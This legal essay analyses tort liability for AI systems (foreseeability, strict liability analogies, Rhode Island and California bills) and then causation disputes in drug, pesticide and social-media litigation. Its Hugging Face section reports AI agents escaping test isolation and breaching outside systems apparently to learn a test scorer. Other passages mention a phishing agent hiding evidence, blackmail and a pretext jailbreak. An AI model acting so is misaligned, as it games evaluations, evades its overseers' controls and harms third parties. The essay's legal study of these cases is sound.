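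English courts take their rule from *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The oil later caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire damage because it was a different kind of damage from the fouling of the wharf, which they could have foreseen.

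In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), the owners of two ships damaged in a fire won their case, even though the same fire had been found unforeseeable in an earlier lawsuit. They presented different evidence, which persuaded the Privy Council that the fire was foreseeable because a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of it. A careful company would not have ignored that risk, because stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

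The exact course of an accident matters less than whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore and was severely burned when one of the lamps fell into the hole and exploded. The House of Lords decided that there was liability even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp.

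A year later, the Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. Nobody at the time knew that intense heat would make the cover release water. The chemicals soon erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The court thought a splash was foreseeable but an eruption from an unknown reaction was not. The man therefore lost his case, although a splash would have burned him in much the same way. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, except that the judges described the risk more narrowly.

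Lawyers face the same choice in AI cases. They could describe the phishing incident in Weil's example as "an AI agent acts dishonestly and someone loses money", which researchers have predicted for years, or as "an agent with an honest instruction chooses identity theft and hides the evidence", which fewer people had in mind. The claimant will argue for the first description and the developer for the second.

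American law offers a somewhat better method. Under § 29 of the Third Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Handing a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot someone, so the adult is not liable if the child drops it and breaks a toe. In an AI case, the court would ask why a careful developer would have taken the precaution that the defendant omitted. A developer isolates a hacking test because the agents might attack other people's computers, so § 29 would cover such an attack even if the agents used a technique that nobody had imagined. It would be less likely to cover the harm if an agent got online and talked a stranger into hurting himself.

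None of these rules requires expert consensus. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, it was enough that a competent engineer would have recognised a small risk. But the test depends on what a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have known, so it is more favourable to defendants than the European development-risk defence.

### Tigers, dogs and AI models

Animals, like AI systems, are property that can act by itself, and the law has long had rules for the harm they cause. Under § 22 of the Third Restatement, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. For other animals, § 23 imposes strict liability only if the owner knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category,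 and the harm results from that tendency. Otherwise, a person bitten by a dog has to prove negligence, though many American states have stricter laws for dog owners.

Under the wild-animal rule, the temperament of the individual animal doesn't matter. In the English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a barking dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. Mr Justice Devlin accepted that this elephant was about as dangerous as a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a species count as dangerous. He added that the keeper of an escaped tiger would be liable to someone who had a heart attack on finding it on their bed, even if the tiger was friendly.

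Weil's comparison with a pet tiger would put frontier models in the first category. Victims of new behaviour would then not have to show that anyone knew what the particular model might do. But people had centuries of experience with tigers before judges made their owners strictly liable, whereas experts still dispute whether frontier models are likely to injure people unless restrained. Courts would have to address that dispute when deciding whether the models belong in the category. "AI" is also too broad to be a useful category, because it includes both an agent trained to break into computers and a program that tidies up spreadsheets.

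The rule for domestic animals fits most AI systems better. A developer would face only a negligence claim the first time its model did something dangerous and surprising, but would face strict liability once it knew of the tendency. Strict liability also applies if the developer "has reason to know" of the tendency, so a developer could not avoid it by ignoring its own test results.

The comparison has two difficulties. First, a dog is still the same animal when it bites again, but developers retrain and replace their models every few months. A court would have to decide whether a new version had inherited the tendency, and experts might well disagree. Second, § 23 requires the tendency to be abnormal for the category. Bulls are normally aggressive, so § 23 does not make a farmer strictly liable for an ordinary bull. If every frontier model occasionally broke out of its tests, doing so would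 no longer be abnormal, and § 23 would stop applying just as the danger became widespread. But by then the argument for treating frontier models like tigers would be much stronger.

### Inferring carelessness from the behaviour

Ramakrishnan would rather adapt negligence law. He starts from the rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. The classic case is *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a passer-by. The passer-by could not say what the workers had done wrong, but barrels rarely fall from windows when people handle them carefully, so a jury could infer negligence. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

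Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend this reasoning to AI models. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to the jury without expert testimony or any further evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for the claimant but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably been careful.

He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first is conduct that is closely comparable to human conduct and would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it. The second is conduct that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would meet both definitions.

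The claimant would not have to explain the behaviour. Jurors know that identity theft is a crime even if researchers disagree about why a model did it. Ramakrishnan also expects claimants to have trouble finding experts. Many people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the developers, and some former employees probably still own shares. Outside testers depend on the developers for access to the models.

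According to Ramakrishnan, a blatant malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He accepts that this inference is not conclusive. Another important possibility, when the behaviour is new, is that the developer tested competently and the fault was too rare to show up. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a million tests, but it will appear about a hundred times in a billion conversations.

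The rule in *Byrne* also relies on common experience of how barrels behave. If an AI failure has never happened before, nobody can say from experience that such failures usually result from carelessness. The inference of carelessness is more reliable when the behaviour is frequent and flagrant. Its weakness for new failures is a reason to prefer the weaker version of the doctrine, in which a jury can still decide that the developer's tests were good enough. Under the stronger version, a developer would lose whenever experts were so evenly divided about its precautions that it could not prove it had been careful.

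Some scholars like negligence because claimants have to investigate a company's conduct, and their findings can warn regulators and the public. A malfunction rule might give claimants less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan replies that they will do so anyway, since juries award more for pain and suffering, and sometimes punitive damages, when a company has behaved badly. He also thinks it may be unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others.

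### Foreseeable losses that negligence law does not cover

A claimant who proves that the harm was foreseeable and the developer careless can still lose if the loss was purely financial, because negligence law usually gives strangers no compensation for such losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused the negligence claim of a lender who lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared. The people who lost money to Weil's phishing agent would be in a similar position if they sued its developer.

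Ramakrishnan thinks this result is plainly wrong for AI agents, but he doesn't want a general duty to prevent financial loss. That would reach much too far, since a programming teacher should not usually have to pay when a former pupil commits fraud. A general duty to prevent emotional distress would also be too broad, because it could make OpenAI liable to users who were distraught when it withdrew its GPT-4o model. He proposes a narrower duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it.

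His best precedent is a New York case, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee had defrauded outsiders, and the state's highest court let them sue the bank for negligent supervision. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he posed a special risk. That reasoning resembles the rule for dogs, and it would help less with a model that had never done anything similar.

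### Rhode Island's bills

Rhode Island's SB 358 would make a developer liable, without proof of carelessness, when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, unless a user or intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. State Senator Victoria Gu, quoted by What's Up Newp (2025), said the legislation focused narrowly on accidental harms, in which an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended.

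H 5224, the House version of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with certain models derived from them. It protects only people who were not using the model, and it excludes defamation.

Many torts depend on the defendant's state of mind, and experts disagree about whether AI systems have one. Under the bill, if a human acting the same way would have had the relevant intention or knowledge, the court presumes that the AI system had it too. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. A court could therefore decide the case without first settling the philosophical dispute.

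The bill still requires some foreseeability, because the model must have "proximately" caused the injury, a term that normally limits liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. A court would probably ask whether stolen money was a foreseeable result of phishing, which it clearly is. If the court asked instead whether anyone could have foreseen that the model would start phishing, the bill would fail in the cases Weil designed it for.

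A developer would have two defences. One covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model does the job badly but does nothing that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. The other applies if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. Ramakrishnan's criticism of treating models as negligent shows how difficult that comparison could be. If nearly every competent doctor relies on one diagnostic model, its error rate is also the profession's error rate, so the model will always seem to meet the standard. If an AI household assistant runs everything in a home and burns it down, there may be no human job to compare it with.

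The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected instead that many products combine several models from different teams, and that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how another company uses its model. The exception for foreseeable conduct partly answers this objection, because the developer would not be strictly liable if the other company could have anticipated the problem, but the exception would not help the developer if the harm surprised everyone.

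The Rhode Island General Assembly's new House bill H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the computing threshold and protects users as well as strangers. The developer escapes strict liability if a user or intermediary intended the conduct or negligently caused it, but no longer escapes it merely because one of them could have foreseen the conduct.

The 2026 bill also makes the two defences absolute, so they would defeat even an ordinary negligence claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a malicious user who tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon by pretending that he needs the information for defence. The model's conduct may have met the standard of a reasonable person, even though the developer neglected to monitor users for signs of malice. Under existing law, a victim could sue over the lack of monitoring, but the 2026 bill might remove that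 claim. The defences also still refer to a "covered model", a term that the bill no longer defines.

On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding SB 358 for further study, and FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists no later action. On 26 March 2026, a House committee did the same with H 8052, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California did enact a much narrower law, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

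The law firm Baker Botts says some developers have attempted the prohibited argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of anyone winning with it. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

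The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that AB 316 would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to foreseeability. Senators clarified the wording on 2 September 2025, and the final text expressly protects such evidence. A developer may not argue that its model acted by itself, but it may argue that no careful company could have predicted what the model did. These two arguments are very close when the behaviour is new. The claimant must still prove every other part of the case.

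### What chatbot companies have argued

In the suits over chatbots and suicide, the companies have mostly relied on arguments other than foreseeability. Character.AI told the court in Megan Garcia's case that its chatbot's output was protected speech and that its app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech, and she allowed products liability claims about the app's design. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the harm was foreseeable.

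OpenAI's answer to Adam Raine's family came closer to an argument about foreseeability. Besides defending its testing, the company said that Raine already had a mental illness, and it blamed his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. AB 316 would allow this argument because it concerns what the user did, but the argument is not very promising. Garcia had sued in October 2024, six months before Raine died, and her allegations, proven or not, were public. After that, a company running a popular chatbot could hardly say that nobody had connected chatbots with a teenager's suicide.

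Later suits against OpenAI concern both suicides and killings, and many repeat the Raine family's claim that the company rushed GPT-4o to market. According to the complaints, its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google model by one day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. First County Bank, which sued in December 2025, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short. These remain allegations, but they suggest that claimants would rather prove that a company ignored a known risk than argue over what it could have predicted.

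### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much less familiar than a harmful conversation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, several of its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. The main cause was an unreleased research model.

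OpenAI would struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment in May, more than two months before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Under *Hughes*, it does not matter that the company may not have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. An attack on somebody else's computers was also the risk that made isolation necessary.

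The agents do not seem to have set out to do damage. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to help them pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's scorer worked. Either motive would be a poor defence for a human intruder, who commits an offence by knowingly entering a system without permission.

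The loss could be a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face. If the agents damaged nothing, the loss is mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing the systems again. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical hypothetical, in which a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys no data, but forces the company to spend heavily on security. He thinks existing tort law gives no remedy. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's Supreme Court refused to treat a former employee's mass e-mails as a trespass because they had neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. A court could fill the gap by creating a duty based on the federal law against hacking, but it would be making new law.

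| Rule | Effect on a claim by Hugging Face | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The warning signs since May make the harm foreseeable | The law may not compensate for the cost of an intrusion that damaged nothing |
| Wild-animal rule, by analogy | Strict liability, if hacking agents are a dangerous category | It covers only physical harm |
| Known-tendency rule, by analogy | Strict liability, because OpenAI had reason to know of the tendency | It covers only physical harm, and the tendency may be normal for such models |
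| Malfunction doctrine | A jury could infer carelessness, since a human would have committed a crime | It helps to prove breach but not a recoverable loss |
| Rhode Island's 2025 bill | Strict liability, unless the user could have anticipated the break-in | OpenAI's own staff were the users |
| Rhode Island's 2026 bill | Strict liability, unless the user's negligence caused the break-in | OpenAI's own staff were the users |
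| California's AB 316 | OpenAI could not argue that its agents acted autonomously | It does not create a claim |

The Rhode Island bills seem to be written for released models, so they would work strangely in an internal test, where the developer is also the user. Read literally, the 2025 bill would spare OpenAI strict liability if its staff could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, so warning signs would help the company's defense. Hugging Face would then have to sue for negligence, and could use the same warning signs to support its claim. A court might refuse to count a developer's own employees as users, and a one-line amendment would settle whether they count.

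The malfunction doctrine would add little after so many admissions. CyberScoop reports that the company itself describes the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, so a jury does not need to infer carelessness. The doctrine would matter more if a developer published nothing and the victim knew only that an AI agent had broken in.

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The computing power would go towards better cyber defences, so the figure does not measure Hugging Face's loss. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Delangue decided against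 suing partly because he thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation, and partly because his company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish for long litigation against the largest developers. In early August he said that the talks were going well, but did not say whether OpenAI had agreed.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that the suit has no merit. The group wants the court to order that the agents be stopped from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The order would protect future victims, but would not pay for Hugging Face's losses. The group will probably have to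 explain why it is entitled to sue over an attack on another company.

### How one incident affects the next claim

Anthropic also lost control of tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed its evaluations and found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The order in which these facts became known affects what each company could have foreseen.

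| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could have learned from it then |
|---|---|---|
| April | The first of Anthropic's breaches | Possibly nobody, since Anthropic found the breaches only in its later review |
| May | The behaviour appears in OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in at Hugging Face | Every developer |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its breaches | Every developer |
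| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, including the missed warnings | Every developer, now with details of what to look for |

A claim over the April breaches would be the hardest of these to prove. The claimant would have to rely on predictions such as the one by van der Merwe and colleagues, who two years earlier had described a hypothetical worm escaping from a model test. A court might well think that prediction was enough, since it was fairly specific. By July, a claimant suing OpenAI could use the company's own test records, but only after obtaining them. A developer whose agents break out of a hacking test in October has almost no argument that the harm was unforeseeable, even if its own models have never done so before. The claimant can show the judge two public admissions and does not need an expert to say that the danger is real.

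These incidents help a claimant only when the harm is similar. They make it easy to foresee that agents under test will enter other people's computers, but they are much less useful to a claimant injured by an agent that blackmailed an employee. That claimant would have to describe the earlier incidents more broadly, perhaps as cases of agents pursuing a goal by unlawful means, and the developer would answer that this description covers almost anything.

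Published incidents would also affect liability differently under Rhode Island's two bills. Once newspapers have reported that agents told to make money sometimes send phishing emails, a user who gives that instruction can reasonably anticipate phishing. Under the 2025 bill, the developer would no longer be strictly liable, so strict liability would apply in fewer cases as the danger became better known. Under the 2026 bill, the developer would remain liable unless the user had been careless, for instance by leaving the agent unsupervised after reading those reports.

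## Proving causation when scientists are divided

A claimant who has shown that a company was careless, or that it is strictly liable, still has to prove that its product or conduct caused the injury. Lawyers divide this into two questions. General causation is whether a thing can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it harmed this claimant. If a hospital blames a computer worm for disabling its machines, only specific causation is in dispute, because everyone accepts that worms can do this. Both questions are hard when a claimant blames a chemical for a common disease, because people who were never exposed to the chemical get the disease too.

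Claimants normally need expert witnesses to prove both general and specific causation. In the United States, a judge first decides whether the jury may hear those witnesses. That decision often ends the case, because a claimant with no admissible expert on general causation has little evidence to present to a jury.

### Two filters on expert testimony

The older test for admitting expert evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). A murder defendant wanted the jury to hear the results of an early lie detector, which measured changes in blood pressure. The federal appeals court in Washington refused, holding that an expert can rely on a scientific technique only if it has gained "general acceptance" in its field. The court did not say how many specialists in the field have to agree.

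The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires the judge to assess whether the testimony is reliable. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the claim, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether the underlying science is generally accepted (De Vido, 2020, *Science, precautionary principle and the law in two recent judgments*). Since general acceptance is only one factor, an expert can testify even if most of the field disagrees.

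Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the current test for admitting expert testimony in federal court. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has stated explicitly that the party calling an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods. The drafters thought that too many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury. The party does not have to persuade the judge that the expert's conclusion is probably right.

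A scientist with an unusual method has a better chance under *Daubert*, because a judge can find the method reliable before the field has adopted it. *Frye* may be easier to satisfy for a scientist who uses ordinary methods but reaches an unusual conclusion. New York and Illinois still use *Frye*, and Illinois judges apply it only to new methods. An epidemiologist who compares disease rates in the normal way could therefore give an Illinois jury an opinion that most epidemiologists reject, whereas a federal judge would also examine how she got from the data to that opinion. The difference may be small in practice. In 2005 the legal scholars Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon found no sign that a state's choice of test affected how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court.

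De Vido describes the risk that "junk science" can distort a court's view of the facts, and the opposite risk that strict procedural rules can keep out new discoveries. English judges have less need to filter expert evidence because they rarely sit with a jury in civil cases. They can restrict it to what the case reasonably requires, but they normally just give a weak opinion little weight.

### Bendectin and silicone breast implants

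*Daubert* was about Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy that, as far as anyone can tell, was harmless. Merrell sold it in the United States from 1956, and tens of millions of women took it. Families began to sue in the 1970s, claiming that it had caused birth defects. About 3% of all babies have a birth defect whatever their mothers took, so a great many Bendectin users were certain to have a baby with one even if the drug caused none.

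Merrell withdrew Bendectin in 1983, when lawsuits and insurance had made it unprofitable. A year later it offered $120 million to settle all claims, but an appeals court overturned the arrangement. More than 800 cases then went to a joint trial in Cincinnati on causation alone, and in 1985 the jury found for Merrell. Some other juries found for the families, including one in Washington that awarded $1.16 million in the case of Carita Richardson. The judge set that verdict aside because the published studies of human pregnancies overwhelmingly contradicted it.

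In Jason Daubert's case, the company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that Bendectin causes malformations. The family's eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and unpublished reanalyses of the human data. In 1995 the appeals court applied the Supreme Court's new test and excluded these experts again. Judge Alex Kozinski considered it significant that none of them had studied the question independently of the litigation. He also held that under California law the family needed evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of the defect. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration approved a drug with the same combination of ingredients.

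Women with silicone breast implants reported lupus, scleroderma and other diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. In December 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against the manufacturer Dow Corning, and in 1992 the FDA took silicone implants off the general market. Few researchers had yet compared disease rates in women with and without implants when Dow Corning and other makers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement in 1994.

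In June 1994 researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a comparison of 749 women with breast implants and 1,498 without. The two groups had connective-tissue diseases at almost the same rate, but with only 15 cases in total, the study could not rule out that implants nearly tripled the risk. Later, larger studies also found no substantial increase. The federal judge in charge of the litigation appointed four independent scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show a link. The Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 1999. By then the original settlement had collapsed under the number of claims, and Dow Corning had been bankrupt since May 1995. Its bankruptcy plan still provided up to $3.2 billion for claimants, with payments from 2004.

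Critics of implants were right about some other harms. The Institute of Medicine found that implants often rupture or cause the surrounding tissue to harden. In 2011 the FDA announced a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, which had played little part in the earlier lawsuits.

If judges had applied stricter filters to expert evidence from the start, Merrell and Dow Corning would have saved a great deal of money. But the same filters would have worked against an asbestos worker who sued over lung cancer in 1950, before the British study that linked asbestos to the disease. Such filters cannot distinguish a false alarm from a correct early warning when the evidence for both is equally thin.

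### Glyphosate

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, saying it had considered a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset. More than 100,000 cases followed, many against Monsanto, which makes the glyphosate product Roundup and now belongs to Bayer.

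The two agencies were partly answering different questions. IARC evaluates whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, while the EPA estimates the risk at the exposures people are likely to have. Judge Vince Chhabria, who managed the federal cases in San Francisco, held in 2018 that IARC's classification could not prove general causation by itself, because claimants needed evidence of cancer at realistic doses. He thought the evidence as a whole was too equivocal for any firm conclusion, but he let three of the claimants' experts testify. He called it a very close question, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, had favoured leaving borderline opinions to the jury in earlier decisions. The 2023 amendment might make another judge less willing to admit such opinions.

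*Hardeman v. Monsanto* was the first federal Roundup case to reach a jury. Edwin Hardeman had used Roundup for more than twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He had also had hepatitis C, another risk factor for lymphoma, but his experts excluded it because treatment had cleared the virus years earlier. The jury considered causation before it heard about Monsanto's conduct, and found that Roundup had been a substantial factor in causing the disease. In March 2019 it awarded about $80 million, which Judge Chhabria reduced to about $25 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2021.

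In August 2018, a California state jury in *Johnson v. Monsanto* awarded $289 million to DeWayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with lymphoma. Monsanto argued that it had no duty to warn of a risk that only a minority of scientists accepted. The California Court of Appeal upheld the failure-to-warn verdict in 2020 but cut the damages to $20.5 million. The Anderson asbestos case tied California's duty to warn to generally accepted science, but it also limited how far a manufacturer can rely on its own doubts. A manufacturer whose tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably decide not to warn and so avoid liability for negligence, but that reasoning is no defense under strict liability. Monsanto's own consultant, James Parry, had reported in 1999 that glyphosate might damage genetic material and had recommended further tests. *Johnson* suggests that the view of a reputable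 minority can be enough to create a duty to warn, even in a state whose rule refers to general acceptance.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) without addressing the scientific dispute. John Durnell had used Roundup for about twenty years, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Court reversed the judgment by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label. The Court treated a verdict that the label should have carried a warning as a conflicting state requirement.

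KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that a cancer warning would not conflict with federal law and that the decision left Durnell "without a remedy". For warnings on pesticide labels, the EPA's view now prevails over a jury's choice between experts. The Court's opinion cites regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union who share that view, but the ruling does not depend on their agreement. A federal appeals court had vacated the EPA's latest decision on glyphosate in 2022, but that did not change the outcome.

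The ruling doesn't end pesticide litigation. The law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* says that makers can still be liable in other ways, and another firm, Bergeson & Campbell, describes the decision as covering one specific category of claims. A claimant who argues that Monsanto should have designed a safer product would still need experts on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Many claimants may never have to argue causation, since a $7.25 billion class settlement in Missouri had preliminary approval, with a hearing set for 19 August 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

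European regulators can act on evidence that would not normally be enough for a claimant to win damages. De Vido discusses *Blaise* (2019), a criminal case in which French activists who had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller challenged the EU's procedure for approving pesticides. The Court of Justice upheld the procedure in light of the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to restrict a substance when there are reasonable grounds for concern but too little data for a detailed risk assessment.

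### The social media trials of 2026

The lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health concern an injury with many possible causes, and experts disagree about general causation. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, expressed more concern in an advisory that year, citing a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. A doubling would be close to Kozinski's threshold if social media caused all of it, but some of the increase may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones.

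The first personal injury trial began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9. She claimed that features such as endless feeds and autoplay caused addictive use that worsened her depression and other problems. According to *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity* (Batt, 2026), the companies concentrated on causation and on their legal protection for content that users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already rejected a request by the companies to end a claim before trial.

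Meta, which owns Instagram, pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that her lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. They did not have to prove that social media was the only cause. The jurors were also told to ignore the content of the posts and videos, which meant separating the effect of an endless feed from the effect of its content. It is hard to see how any study of ordinary users could do that precisely.

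Kuhl's rulings affected what the jury learned about other causes. After a psychiatrist, Kara Bagot, testified for Kaley, Meta wanted to use a housing application in which Kaley had listed several childhood traumas but not social media addiction. Fox Business' *Judge blocks Meta from introducing 'exaggerated' claims in social media trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl thought Kaley had exaggerated to get housing, and Meta dropped the request.

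On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors had deliberated for more than 40 hours. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that they were not unanimous, but a California civil jury needs only nine of twelve votes. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

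Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts keep saying the premise of the verdicts is wrong, and that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product design defects. One verdict is poor evidence on the scientific question. A jury heard about one woman's life in detail and decided that her account was more likely true than not. The jury could be right even if social media has little effect on the average teenager, because some people may be much more vulnerable than others.

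No other jury has decided a case like Kaley's. The claimant in the next test case settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then withdrew the claims against Meta, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports. Two more teenagers settled with every defendant by 2 November, before opening statements. The companies also paid $27 million to settle with a school district in Kentucky. More than 3,000 other personal cases remain, according to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026), and the next school trial is due in February 2027.

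State governments have won much larger sums, partly because they can argue that a company misled the public and need not prove what made a particular child ill. New Mexico obtained judgments of $942 million against Meta over children's safety. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. Those settlements ended a federal trial that had only just begun. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Block States' Damages Expert In Addiction Trial* that the judge had refused before the trial to exclude the states' damages expert. Like the implant settlement, these payments reflect what a trial might have cost the company and are weak evidence about the science.

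### The arithmetic of "more likely than not"

Even when scientists agree that a product is harmful, the standard of proof can leave every victim without compensation. Suppose a chemical raises the rate of a disease by half. Among the people exposed to it, 200 would have become ill anyway and 100 more become ill because of the chemical. No test can tell the two groups apart. For each of the 300 patients, the chance that the chemical was responsible is 100 in 300, or 33%. A claimant needs more than 50%, so all 300 lose, including the 100 whom the chemical made ill.

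The relative risk, R, is the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The share of cases among exposed people that is due to the exposure is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. This is why Kozinski required proof that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. In the English case *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women who had suffered blood clots sued the makers of certain contraceptive pills. The judge found a relative risk of about 1.7 compared with older pills, which gives a 41% probability of causation, and the women lost.

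Under proportional liability, the company would pay each claimant their loss multiplied by the probability that the company caused it. The table assumes that every patient loses $300,000 and that 200 would have become ill anyway.

| Relative risk | Cases due to the chemical | Harm the company caused | Paid under the 50% rule | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
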